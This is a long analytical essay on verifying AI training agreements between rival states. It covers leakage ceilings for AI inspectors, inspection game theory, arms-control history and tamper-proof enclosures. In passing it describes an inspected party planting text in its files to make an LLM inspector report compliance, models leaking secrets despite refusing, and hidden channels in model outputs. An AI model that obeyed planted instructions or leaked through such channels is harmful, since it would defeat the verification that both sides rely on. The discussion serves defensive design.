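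Noise can also keep actual leakage well below the ceiling. *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (2026) simulated advertisers who aim many narrow campaigns at the same people and try to infer a private attribute from who responds. If each campaign returned one yes or no per person, 160 campaigns could reveal up to 160 bits about each person, and a yes/no attribute is only one bit. Yet the attacks reached an AUC of only about 0.64 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the platform reported only totals, the signal that the attacks used disappeared. But the users were synthetic, and a better attack than the ones tested might do more. The ceiling doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, so it is the safer number to write into an agreement between rivals.

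### Forty questions, 80 bits

Rowstron applied the formula to his prototype AI inspector, which deals with two other software agents. The verifier's agent breaks a broad question, such as whether a codebase implements the system described in a paper, into narrow ones that need only a one-word answer. The inspected party's agent serves files on request. The inspector is the only one of the three that both sides trust.

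The inspected party gives the inspector a list of its files with a digital fingerprint of each one, along with the signed ticket that limits the questions. The fingerprints prevent the inspected party from swapping a file halfway through. The inspector and the inspected party's agent keep a running fingerprint of their exchanges and sign it. The verifier receives a signed certificate with each answer. At the end, the inspector writes a full report of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the inspected party can open it.

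With 40 questions and four permitted answers, a session can reveal at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits. Half of those bits come from allowing "unsure" and "error" as well as "true" and "false". An honest verifier gains little from the extra options, but a hostile one could try to word a question so that each of the four answers stands for a different value of part of a secret, and the filter would let all four through. It would then need 128 questions instead of 256 to extract a 256-bit key.

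Rowstron used a formal verification tool to confirm that neither the verifier nor an eavesdropper obtains the files during the protocol. This addresses theft in transit but not what the verifier can work out from the answers, which only the 80-bit cap limits.

### What the audits found

The experiments tested whether the inspector gives correct answers. They did not measure leakage. Rowstron put five broad questions to the system about each of the 21 code repositories:

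- whether the code implements the paper
- whether there is good evidence that the paper's results came from it
- whether it is complete and tested
- whether it is of production or prototype quality
- whether its cryptography is correct

The answers to the first two should normally be "yes", and 37 of 42 were. Rowstron checked the other five and thought the system was right. One repository lacked the core components that its paper described. Another lacked the scripts for reproducing the results, but according to the system's explanation, the paper directs readers to a different branch of the repository. If a treaty inspector had returned "not compliant" for a reason like that, it would have been a false alarm.

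As a control, Rowstron reran the audits, giving the verifier's agent a randomly chosen wrong paper for each repository. All 42 answers about whether the code matched the paper and produced its results became "no". This is good evidence that the system does not simply approve whatever it is shown.

The other 63 answers concern only the code, which had not changed, so they should have stayed the same, but 18 of them (29%) changed. Rowstron's figure of less than 20% is correct as a share of all 105 answers. Of the 21 answers on whether the cryptography was correct, 8 changed, and 5 of those switched between "yes" and "no". Rowstron says the changed answers seem to be borderline cases. That may be right, but a verifier with an unreliable inspector would want to ask important questions more than once, and each repetition uses up some of the budget.

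Rowstron also gave a coding tool full access to the code and papers. Its answers agreed with the system's on every question about whether the code matched the paper and produced the paper's results, and differed on 11 of the other 63 questions. But the tool ran on the same language model as the inspector, so they could make the same mistakes.

In an audit of the prototype itself, the system found that a draft of the paper described a limit on the number of questions, but the code did not yet include that limit. A verifier would want an inspector to catch this kind of gap between claim and practice.

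The prototype was far from a setup that rival states could use. Rowstron emulated the enclosure on an ordinary computer, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a commercial model running outside the enclosure, read the files. The 80-bit cap limits what the verifier learns, but the company that runs the model sees every passage the inspector sends it. If that company were based in the verifier's country, the cap would protect very little. The design can also run a smaller, somewhat less capable model inside the enclosure.

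The inspected party can also hide text in its files that instructs the inspector to report compliance. Rowstron doesn't claim to prevent this and relies instead on the signed record, which would preserve evidence for a later lawsuit. But two rival states have no court for such a lawsuit, and the report containing that evidence is encrypted for the state that hid the text.

### Caps that outlast the session

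A cap of 80 bits per session is useful only if one session is enough. In the audit of the prototype, the five broad questions broke down into 8, 10, 10, 5 and 6 narrow ones. That makes 39, one short of the 40-question limit in Rowstron's example. A sixth broad question took another 10, which would have exceeded the limit if all six shared a session, but Rowstron doesn't say whether they did. The audits of the 21 repositories took 23 to 54 narrow questions each, with an average of 38, and seven took more than 40. Those seven must have had a higher limit, used more than one session, or run without the limit in force. An audit with 54 questions could reveal up to 108 bits.

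Rowstron says the budget makes it infeasible to reconstruct a 256-bit key. This is true of one session, but after four the total is 320 bits, more than the whole key. In practice three would be enough, because 240 bits leave only 16 unknown, and any computer can try all 65,536 possibilities almost instantly. With a 128-bit key, one session would leave 48 bits unknown, or about 280 trillion possibilities, which a state with good computers could search.

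So the agreement needs a cap on total queries that applies for as long as the secret must be kept. The inspector can't enforce the cap by itself, because Rowstron designed it to keep no memory between sessions, which is a sensible defence against tampering. But the system issues a signed certificate for every answer, and the inspected party signs an acknowledgement of each one. The two governments could count these records and reject any query that would take the total over the cap.

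A lifetime cap works well for secrets that expire. If a data centre replaces its keys every month, the verifier has to start over each time, so the cap can reset. A schedule of training runs loses much of its value once the models are public. But a facility's location can stay secret for decades, and a cap lasting that long would eventually run out and end the inspections. The parties would do better to exclude any question that bears on such a secret. Weekly sessions of 80 bits each add up to 41,600 bits over ten years, or about two typed pages. That is tiny compared with a set of model weights, but two pages could list every important computing site in a country.

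### What the bit count leaves out

The number of bits leaked doesn't measure how much the information matters to a government. A single bit confirming that a military programme exists can matter far more than forty bits about how a laboratory formats its code. A ceiling on leaked bits also protects large files such as model weights far better than short secrets such as dates and places.

How useful a bit is also depends on what the verifier already knows. If satellite pictures have narrowed a cluster's location to 16 sites, four yes/no answers are enough to identify the right one. The ceiling still holds, since those answers carry no more than four bits. Daley lists sources that a rival could combine with official answers, including power consumption, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements. He also warns that records of chip availability and outages may reveal how reliable a country's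 computing base is.

The formula covers only the answers, but a computer system also gives off other signals, such as how long it takes to respond. In Rowstron's audit of the prototype, six simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds to answer. If a verifier can reliably tell 16 different delays apart, each delay can carry four bits, so a session of 40 answers could leak 160 bits on top of the 80 in the answers themselves. Rowstron suggests that the inspector could take the same time over every answer, for example 20 minutes, but did not build this. Forty questions would then take more than 13 hours, which seems acceptable for a treaty, although his audits of the repositories took only 20 to 85 minutes.

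The verifier also learns something when a session stops early. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines a method of oversight in which AI systems argue a question to help a judge reach a better decision. It concludes that accurate transcripts can still disclose a great deal and that any count of disclosure should include aborted exchanges. Within one session, early stopping reveals little extra. If each answer has four options and the verifier can stop after any answer, the number of possible outcomes grows by about a third, which adds less than half a bit to the ceiling on disclosure. More can leak if the verifier can provoke an abort whenever a secret has a particular value and then start a new session that the budget doesn't count. An aborted session should therefore count in full against the budget.

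One way to deal with signals outside the answers is to list them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for verifying the output of commercial language models, specifies everything that its interface reveals. This includes the number of hidden reasoning steps (measured in tokens, the units in which models process text), how often the service reuses stored results, error messages and the timing of the output. The design withholds other information, such as a running count of all requests, which would show how busy the service is. An AI agreement could include a similar list in an annex, but its contents would have to be chosen with different risks in mind. For example, *FlashProve-Next* allows a public log of outages, which is harmless for a company selling access to a chatbot, but Daley warns that such a log could expose a national computing base.

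A fixed list of answers limits how much each check can reveal, whereas nobody knows how to work out a useful ceiling for a paragraph written by a language model. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that models that correctly refused to reveal a secret in their working text still leaked information about it in their other output. An attacker who has studied a model once can use the results against everyone who uses it, and the technique partly transfers to other models. To prevent this, the model would have to write much the same text whatever the secret was, and the paper reports no clear way to train a model to do that for secrets in ordinary language. An inspector that must answer with one of four words may also let a secret influence its choice, but each answer can reveal at most two bits.

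*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) takes a looser approach that would allow fuller answers. A second language model reads each output and predicts whether it leaks sensitive input, and the system signs a statement that this model made the judgment. The signature proves that the check took place, but not that its result was correct.

### Measuring leakage by attack

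The system's design sets an upper limit on how much the answers can leak. Engineers can find a lower limit by attacking the system and recording how much they recover. The true leakage lies between the two.

Daley gives no figures from the six-task study he cites, so his article does not show how much leakage remained. *MNC* (2026) describes one way to measure it. In its example, several AI agents know why their users are busy, but a coordinator does not need those reasons to find a time when everyone can meet. The paper calls a disclosure sufficient if the recipient can do its declared job using only that disclosure and public information. Several attackers then try to guess the protected reason from the messages. The leakage is how much better the most successful attacker does than it could with public information alone.

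For a treaty, the declared job would be to decide whether the other side is complying. Testers could plant secrets in an artificial log and count how many an attacker recovers using the full query budget, though the result would depend on how good the attackers are. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes between finding a prompt that makes a model leak and certifying that every prompt in a defined set keeps the chance of a leak below a limit. A search with a limited budget that finds no leak does not prove that there is none. No one has seriously attacked Rowstron's prototype. In his audit of it, he looked for evidence of an attempt to extract information from the system and found one, of low quality.

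Attacks are still worth running because they can expose a signal that the designers left out of the calculation. If testers recover 100 bits from a session with a ceiling of 80, some information must be escaping by another route, such as timing.

### What the questions give away

The verifier's questions can also expose its own secrets. In Rowstron's system, the inspected party receives a log of every question, along with the inspector's reasons for each answer. A state that reads 40 questions from its rival will learn a lot about what the rival suspects. If several concern jobs that ran at one site on one weekend, the state may conclude that the rival has a source there.

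The verifier's questions are free text, so no formula as simple as the ceiling limits how much they reveal. One sentence can carry more than the 80 bits the verifier receives in a whole session. Even when the verifier only chooses which record to examine, picking one of 1,000 because of a tip can reveal up to 10 bits about its suspicions. A random draw reveals nothing about them, so the verifier can hide a targeted check among random ones. If one of 50 checks is targeted and the rest are random, the other side can't tell which one came from a tip unless that record stands out.

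Rivals could also learn from questions they were never meant to see. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tests how much an adversary can work out about an AI research agent's private documents from the queries the agent sends in the open. Its scoring gives partial credit, for example to an adversary that learns a company has a confidential figure of 40% related to relocation, but not which employees or which year the figure refers to.

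Encrypting the questions so that only the enclosure can read them would partly help, but in Rowstron's design the inspected party's agent serves the files, so it sees which ones the inspector opens. Reading the entire log for every question would hide that pattern of access, but the inspector would have to examine 1,000 records each time instead of a few.

The inspected party can count questions even when their content is hidden. *COD-ssi* (2026), a protocol for digital credentials, lets a verifier obtain particular items from a credential without the holder learning which ones. The holder can still refuse further requests once the verifier reaches a quota. The protocol works for looking up items on a list, but questions that require judgment are harder to hide this way.

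If questions are secret, the inspected party cannot object that a question has nothing to do with the agreement. Rowstron suggests an extension in which the inspected party approves each question before the inspector answers it. This gives the inspected party the most control, but it also lets it see all of the verifier's suspicions in advance, and refusing a question would itself reveal information. Alternatively, both governments could agree on a list of permitted questions beforehand and have the enclosure reject anything else. The verifier could then send only the encrypted number of a question. With a list of 32 questions, an inspected party that managed to read the number would learn at most five bits each time.

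## Setting the number between deterrence and secrecy

The 90% goal requires 206 checks on the log of 1,000 records, and their verdicts can reveal up to 206 bits. A budget of 206 checks is sensible if it falls between the fewest checks worth agreeing to, which depends on how tempted the inspected party is to cheat, and the most that party will accept, which depends on how much the leaked bits would hurt it.

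### The detection probability that deters

Game theorists have worked on the deterrence half of this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of inspections. They model it as an inspection game, a contest between an inspector with limited resources and a party that could profit by breaking a rule. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), the ideal inspection scheme induces the inspected party to obey.

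Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the simplest version. A state that keeps the agreement gets zero. If it cheats and the inspector misses the violation, it gains d, and if the inspector catches it, it loses b. With a detection probability of P, cheating is worth (1 − P)d − Pb on average. This is negative, so that cheating doesn't pay, when

P > d/(d + b).

The next table applies this to the invented log, with 10 bad records and an inspector that always recognises them. The figures are illustrations.

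| Loss if caught | Detection probability needed | Checks on the log |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the gain | 20% | 23 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 67 |
| One-ninth of the gain | 90% | 206 |

These ratios reproduce the IAEA's three levels. A negotiator who relies on checks alone and accepts a 20% chance of detection is assuming that being caught would hurt the other side at least four times as much as cheating undetected would help it. Insisting on 90% allows for a gain up to nine times as large as the loss. At the threshold, the state has no preference between complying and cheating, so a real agreement would need a few more checks than the table gives.

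False alarms raise the threshold, because a state that may be accused anyway has less reason to comply. Let α be the chance that an inspection wrongly accuses a compliant state, and f the harm the accusation does to it. The threshold becomes (d + fα)/(d + b). If b equals d and f is half as large, a false-alarm rate of 10% for the whole inspection raises the threshold only from 50% to 52.5%. But if the inspector wrongly flags 1% of innocent records, 206 checks produce a false-alarm rate of 87%, which raises the threshold to about 72%.

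### A floor and a ceiling

The floor is the smallest number of checks that reaches the threshold. From here on, the ceiling is the most leakage that the inspected government will accept. (In the previous section, it was the most that a set of answers can reveal.) An agreement is possible only if the floor number of checks would leak less than the ceiling.

Suppose the inspected state will let at most 100 bits leak from the log, and the inspector returns one yes/no verdict per record. Each verdict can leak at most one bit, so the state can allow 100 checks. That is enough for a verifier that needs 23 or 67 checks. If the verifier needs 206, the two governments can't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to none. If the inspector may choose from four answers for each record, each answer can leak two bits, so the limit falls to 50 checks and an agreement that requires 67 is no longer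 possible either.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this condition explains much of the history of arms races. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on its militaries in 2016, and rivals that agreed to arm less could often keep the same balance of power for less money. Fear of cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't, but it is incomplete, because a state can dispel that fear by letting the other side's inspectors go wherever they like. Coe and Vaynman argue that states don't do this because the inspectors would also learn how to defeat them.

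In the model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. In each period, the monitoring state either proposes a settlement of their dispute or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the proposal, and whether to invest secretly in arms. An investment succeeds with probability λ (lambda), and everyone then sees the new weapons. If it fails, the monitoring state still notices the attempt with probability τ (tau), which is higher when the other state has opened itself to monitoring.

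A deal without inspections can last if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

δ (delta), a number slightly below 1, discounts the future. S is the total the two states save by having a deal, k is the cost of one attempt to arm, and G is how much better off the cheater would be with new arms than if it were caught and punished. The left side is the benefit the cheater risks losing, multiplied by the chance of detection. The right side is the average profit from trying to arm.

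In an invented example, everything in dispute is worth 100. In a conflict today, the monitoring state would end up with 60 and the other state with 30, and the fighting would destroy the remaining 10. With new arms, the other state would expect 70. Each attempt to arm uses up 0.5 and succeeds 10% of the time, and δ is 0.99. The monitoring state then has to notice at least 28% of failed attempts. If attempts succeed 20% of the time, it has to notice at least 69%, so a state that could arm faster has to be watched more closely.

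Inspections raise τ, but they can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict. The model's second condition limits that improvement. With the same numbers, the value the monitoring state expects from a conflict can rise from 60 to about 66. Above that, no settlement gives both sides enough to keep the deal. The monitoring state would do better to use what it had learned, and the other state, knowing this, would refuse the inspections.

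Leaks can also raise the floor, the minimum share of failed attempts the monitoring state must notice. If openness raised that state's prospects to 64 and lowered the other's to 28, the floor would rise from 28% to 40%. A conflict would destroy only 8, so the two states would have less to lose by letting the deal collapse. A negotiator therefore can't work out the floor first and then weigh secrets against it.

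If monitoring revealed nothing useful in a conflict, a deal would always be possible in this model, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. With enough access, the monitoring state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm. They assume that inspections cost nothing and that a compliant state never triggers an alarm, though they expect frequent false alarms to make deals harder to sustain.

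The temptation to cheat also depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance much less when a hundred are allowed. Daley's imagined agreement forbids only undeclared training runs, so a cheater would gain surprise but not a capability that the other side has given up. Deterring cheating should therefore take fewer checks than it would under a ban on the runs themselves, though how many fewer depends on what a surprise would be worth.

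### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three cases, including Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended those programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. According to the study on which the paper relies, Saddam Hussein feared for his own survival. The Central Intelligence Agency had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office responsible for concealing weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide serious weapons work. Any inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have shown it how to reach him. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt.

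In Iraq, deterring cheating took more inspections than Saddam could accept without exposing too many secrets, and the United States didn't realise where his limit was. Recorded conversations in which his officials discuss the danger from inspections are strong evidence that Iraq resisted them for this reason. Coe and Vaynman's further claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security is harder to accept, because Washington was trying to overthrow Saddam throughout the period and might not have settled for a disarmed Iraq that he still ruled.

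The great powers of the 1920s and 1930s agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to verify the limits. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to military ones, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain refused such inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. One minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. A state that resists inspection may therefore be hiding weakness, which makes it hard for outsiders to guess how many checks it would accept.

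An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which could count missiles in fixed silos without permission. Missiles on mobile launchers could evade satellites, so the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspections. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. Later it proposed monitoring a single production plant with a sensor that would recognise a banned missile leaving the gate without revealing the design of permitted ones. It knew this would let some violations through, but judged it sufficient.

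Soviet political leaders had also come to expect less harm from inspections. They decided that the military's objections had more to do with bureaucratic excess and incompetence than with secrets that mattered. This fits the theory, but leaders who already wanted an agreement for other reasons would also have been glad to find that the secrets mattered less than their generals said.

Together the three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure is their total spending, not the share caused by fear of leaks. Coe and Vaynman show that officials in several countries raised the problem repeatedly, including in private documents, so it was unlikely to be just an excuse.

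### Technology that improves monitoring and spying together

A new instrument can lower both the number of checks needed for deterrence and the number a state can allow without exposing too many secrets. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) evaluates a monitoring technology by whether a state can use it without the other's consent, whether it makes violations or other secrets easier to hide, and whether it gives what she calls demonstrable control. A monitoring state has this control if it can limit what an instrument collects and prove to the other side that it has done so. Human inspectors offer little demonstrable control. The host can decide where they go and confiscate their notes, but it can't stop them from looking around or check what they remember.

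Small satellites can help verify an agreement without revealing more secrets, because they watch from outside a state's borders and governments already use them for spying. The more a verifier of computing can learn from satellites and other intelligence, the less it has to learn from checks on the log.

Vaynman expects AI to make agreements less likely. AI can search satellite pictures quickly, but it fails in unexpected ways, and a cheater can fool it with decoys or fake images. Its owner keeps the algorithms secret and often can't explain their output. An inspected state would also find it harder to know which details are dangerous to reveal once its rival can use AI to combine them with everything else it has collected.

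She was writing about AI that analyses whatever an inspection brings back, whereas the enclosed inspectors described earlier release only verdicts. Both sides can therefore know the most those verdicts can reveal without understanding the model. That meets much of her demand for demonstrable control, provided the enclosure is sound and the verdicts are the only way out. It doesn't address her other two objections, because a deceived inspector still returns "compliant" and a rival with better analysis learns more from each answer. If AI improves faster at combining clues than at recognising disguises, the maximum number of checks compatible with secrecy will fall while the minimum needed for deterrence rises.

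Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would see everything and report only whether the state was complying. An AI inspector in an enclosure is an automated version of this third party. They warn that both states have to trust the third party to report cheating and to keep out the other side's spies, and the inspection teams in Iraq failed to keep spies out.

### When every check has a price

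The floor is the minimum number of checks needed to deter a rival that weighs gains against losses. Some rivals may cheat anyway, because they misjudge the situation or because an official acts without permission. Against them, each extra check is worth making as long as it reduces the expected damage from cheating by more than the harm it does, including through leaked secrets.

Let V be the loss from a missed violation and c the cost of one check, including the secrets it gives away. If the sample is a small share of a log of N records with D bad ones, the chance of missing all the bad ones is about e^(−nD/N), where e is roughly 2.718. The total expected cost of n checks is then

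V·e^(−nD/N) + cn.

One more check lowers the first term by about (VD/N)·e^(−nD/N) and raises the second by c. The total is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

n* = (N/D)·ln(VD/(Nc)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If one record in 100 is bad and a missed violation costs as much as 1,000 checks, n* is 100 × ln 10, or 230 checks, and the detection probability is 90%. If each check costs twice as much, n* falls to 100 × ln 5, or 161, and detection to 80%. These figures suit a long log. In the log of 1,000 records, where 230 checks cover nearly a quarter of the whole, the same numbers of checks detect the violation about 93% and 83% of the time.

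Each time the harm assigned to a check doubles, the formula allows 69 fewer checks, until it reaches zero. It gives zero once a missed violation does no more harm than 100 checks. It also gives zero at the original harm per check if the cheater can hide the run in one record per 1,000. Random sampling is the wrong tool in that case, because each check has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a loss equal to the harm from 1,000 checks.

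V has to account for the chance that a violation happens. If the loss is worth 10,000 checks and the verifier thinks a violation is 10% likely, V is also 1,000 checks. By this reasoning, a verifier that grows less suspicious over the years should want fewer checks.

The choice of c matters more in a negotiation. A verifier that counts only its own staff and equipment ignores the secrets the other side loses through its checks. If each check harms the inspected party as much as it costs the verifier, the verifier would ask for 230 checks, while 161 would minimise the two sides' combined cost. In a reciprocal agreement each state is both verifier and inspected party, so it bears both costs and has a reason to seek the lower number.

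The formula can give a number of checks far above the floor. If a cheater's possible loss equals its gain, 67 checks on the log are enough to deter it, and a verifier certain of this would not need the other 94 or 163. The extra checks protect a verifier that may be wrong about the rival.

### Announcing the plan

A verifier that thinks its checks have deterred the other state will be tempted to skip them, since checking an honest state has drawbacks and finds no violations. The other state can foresee this and will cheat if it expects no inspection, but the verifier will inspect if it expects cheating. Neither can settle on a fixed choice, so both end up acting partly at random.

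In an invented example, an inspection catches half of all violations and wrongly accuses an honest state one time in five. The verifier loses 5 units from a false alarm, 50 from a violation it catches (because the agreement has failed) and 100 from one it misses. The other state gains 1 from undetected cheating, loses 4 if caught and loses 1 from a false alarm. If neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the verifier inspects in 43% of rounds and the state cheats in about 4%, so the verifier loses an average of 3.8 units per round.

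Now suppose the verifier announces that it will inspect a random 44% of rounds, and the other state believes it. Complying is then slightly better for the state in every round. The verifier inspects almost exactly as often as before, but its average loss falls to about 0.4 units, all of it from false alarms.

Game theorists call it inspector leadership when an inspector publicly commits to a random inspection schedule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) credits the idea to Michael Maschler, who published it in 1966, and shows that it also works when an inspector has to spread a few inspections over many periods. The inspector commits to the same random schedule it would have used without an announcement, and the inspected party obeys as long as inspections remain. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) describes leadership as a natural fit for inspections. Only the inspector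 can lead, because a state that has promised to obey cannot openly announce that it will sometimes break its promise.

Avenhaus applies the same idea to how sensitive an inspection should be. A more sensitive test catches more cheating but also leads to more false accusations. In his leadership game, the inspector announces the false-alarm rate it will tolerate, and its best choice is the lowest rate that still deters cheating.

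The announcement covers the number of checks and the method of drawing them, but not which records the draw will pick. The other side has to believe it, and von Stengel mentions a roulette wheel or another random device whose odds they can verify. A treaty that fixes the number of checks can help make the announcement believable, but only if the verifier has to carry them out. The leadership argument is therefore a reason for a query budget to include a minimum as well as the maximum most people would expect, so that the verifier cannot quietly stop checking in a year when relations are good or money is short.

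### Unknown payoffs and "adequate" verification

Avenhaus applied an inspection game to ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where everyone knows the payoffs because a passenger either pays the fare or risks a fine. His model predicts that the share of passengers checked will equal the fare divided by the fine, and that the fines will then exactly cover the cost of the checks. The actual figures roughly matched the first prediction, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognise inspectors in time, and that inspectors take too little account of when and how often different people travel.

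Nobody knows the price of an undeclared training run, or how much its discovery would harm the government behind it. Each side also has reasons to misstate what it does know. A verifier that wants more access will exaggerate the other side's temptation to cheat, and an inspected party that wants less will exaggerate the harm from leaks. Suppose deterrence requires at least 67 checks and secrecy allows at most 100. If the verifier claims to need 130 and the inspected party claims to tolerate only 50, they will appear to have no number they can both accept, even though any number from 67 to 100 would work. Reciprocity gives some protection against this, because a state that demands 130 checks must open its own records to 130.

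Penalties are uncertain too, because a government that catches a cheater may not punish it for fear of hurting its own economy or starting a crisis. Suppose the government carries out the penalty with probability r and otherwise lets the cheater keep its gain. The detection probability needed to deter cheating is then d/(d + b) divided by r. If the loss is four times the gain, a penalty carried out only half the time raises the required detection probability from 20% to 40% and the number of checks from 23 to 50. If the loss equals the gain, the same penalty raises the required detection probability to 100%, and if r is any lower, no number of checks will deter cheating. Negotiators could then do more by making the response automatic than by asking for more access.

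Officials and political scientists have objected to this kind of analysis because it assumes that a state which has ratified a treaty might break it. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what the state would get by cheating.

A more serious objection is that governments don't decide whether verification is adequate by calculation. Nancy Gallagher's 1997 article on the politics of verification is subtitled "Why 'How Much?' Is Not Enough", and Coe and Vaynman list her among the scholars who see domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. They reply that domestic politics is so difficult only because transparency and security usually conflict severely, so each side refuses the monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. This may be right about the Cold War, but governments still have to make a political judgment. The 2015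 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called that inadequate. Coe and Vaynman answer that Iran might have rejected anything more and that imperfect monitoring may be enough. A country's government and legislature have to decide how much undetected cheating it can live with, because no formula can determine that.

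The calculation can still show what a disagreement is about. The next table, whose figures are illustrative, starts from a loss equal to the gain, a penalty that is certain, and 10 bad records, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Detection probability needed | Checks on the log |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67 |
| The gain is nine times the loss | 90% | 206 |
| The government carries out the penalty three times in four | 67% | 105 |
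| The violation touches only 5 records | 50% | 130 |
| The inspector recognises 80% of bad records | 50% | 84 |
| Intelligence has a separate 30% chance of finding the run | 50%, of which checks must supply 29% | 34 |

Two officials who want 67 and 206 checks may disagree only about how badly the rival wants to cheat. Engineers can't settle that, but heavier penalties in the treaty could. If the numbers are 67 and 130, the officials may disagree about how few records a cheater needs, and a study of real logs would help. With a ceiling of 100 yes/no verdicts, a deal is ruled out in the fourth row but still possible in the fifth, so both sides would gain more from finding out how small a run can be hidden than from improving the inspector from 80% to 100%.

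## Getting more detection from fewer answers

A state that will let at most 100 bits leak from its log can still accept 206 checks if the inspector gives a single "batch verdict" on the whole sample. The verdict is "not compliant" if any record breaks the agreement and "compliant" otherwise. The chance of catching the violation stays at 90%, while the most the answers can reveal falls from 206 bits to 1.

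The next table compares ways of grouping the answers for the invented log. The figures are illustrative, based on an inspector who always recognises a bad record and flags one in 1,000 innocent records.

| Records examined | Verdicts returned | Chance of catching the violation | Chance of a false alarm on a compliant log | Most the answers can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 206 | 206 | 90% | 19% | 206 bits |
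| 206 | 10, each on 20 or 21 records | 90% | 19% | 10 bits |
| 206 | 1 | 90% | 19% | 1 bit |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 63% | 1 bit |

With a single verdict, secrecy no longer limits how many records the inspector may open. The remaining limits are the cost of examining records and the risk of a false alarm, which grows with the sample.

### Commit first, choose afterwards

Both sides have to trust how the inspector reached its verdict. The verifier needs to know that the inspected party did not alter the records after learning which ones the inspector would open. The inspected party needs to know that only the verdict leaves the building. Cankaya tries to meet both needs without a chip that both sides trust, because he thinks rival states are unlikely to be able to build one.

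In his design, the devices on the network cables divide the traffic into portions without interpreting it, and the verifier receives only the commitment string for each portion. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the inspected party a copy of the signal, so it can recompute every string from its own stored data and confirm that nothing else went out.

When the verifier later names a random selection of strings, the inspected party feeds the matching data into an enclosure inside its own data centre. The enclosure is cut off from every network and contains at least three computers with different hardware and software. The inspected party, the verifier and a third party each trust one of them. Each computer confirms that the data match the strings, repeats the computation that the data describe, and checks it against the rules. Repeating the computation may take a powerful AI chip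 that nobody fully trusts, so the computer gives the chip only the inputs and withholds the claimed result, which a tampered chip could otherwise copy.

The enclosure releases a result only if the computers agree. When nothing is wrong, the result need only be the list of strings the verifier asked about. Arms control researchers have built similar systems for nuclear warheads. One, CIVET, analyses a detector's readings on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and gives inspectors only a go or no-go result.

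The random draw also needs protection, because a verifier that controlled it could target secrets and an inspected party that controlled it could avoid checks that would reveal its violation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) includes a method that would work here, although the paper uses it to fill in parts of network messages. Each side commits to a random number before either reveals its own, and a fixed rule combines the two. Neither side can control the result as long as the other's number is random.

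Because the strings are permanent, the verifier can recheck old records with better software, so a cheater has to fool future inspectors as well as the present one. But each recheck uses some of the budget, and discovering a violation years late may be of little use.

The strings do not correspond to whole files or jobs, so the inspected party supplies a list of what each stretch of strings contains. A reader who commented on Cankaya's draft worried that the inspected party would control how its activity maps onto the strings, and could exploit that. A cheater that managed to fit its whole run into one record would raise the required sample from 206 to 900. The agreement would therefore have to specify how the devices group data, which Cankaya also asks for.

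The ceiling on leakage also depends on what the enclosure releases when it finds a violation. The draft suggests pointing to the strings of the suspicious data. If the enclosure may list any of the 206 records, there are 2^206 possible lists, and the ceiling is back at 206 bits. If it may name only the first bad record in the order of the draw, there are 207 possible outputs, and the ceiling is just under 8 bits.

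### What nobody has built

The complete system has been designed but not built. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation of their network device handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other engineers have built devices that clean network traffic at that speed, but those designs assume that one party can trust the device. The team expects a hardware demonstration to cost about as much as a small group's salaries for a few months.

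Cankaya also notes that nobody has yet implemented the cleaning function in the kind of simple, fixed chip he thinks a treaty would require. He lists open questions about how the devices should raise an alarm when two mutually distrusting processors disagree, how to power the enclosure securely, and how to load data and instructions into it.

The inspected party could also smuggle results out inside the text that its AI models produce. Repeating a computation on different hardware can give slightly different results, so a check has to tolerate small mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that could amount to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Repeating the computation exactly would close this channel.

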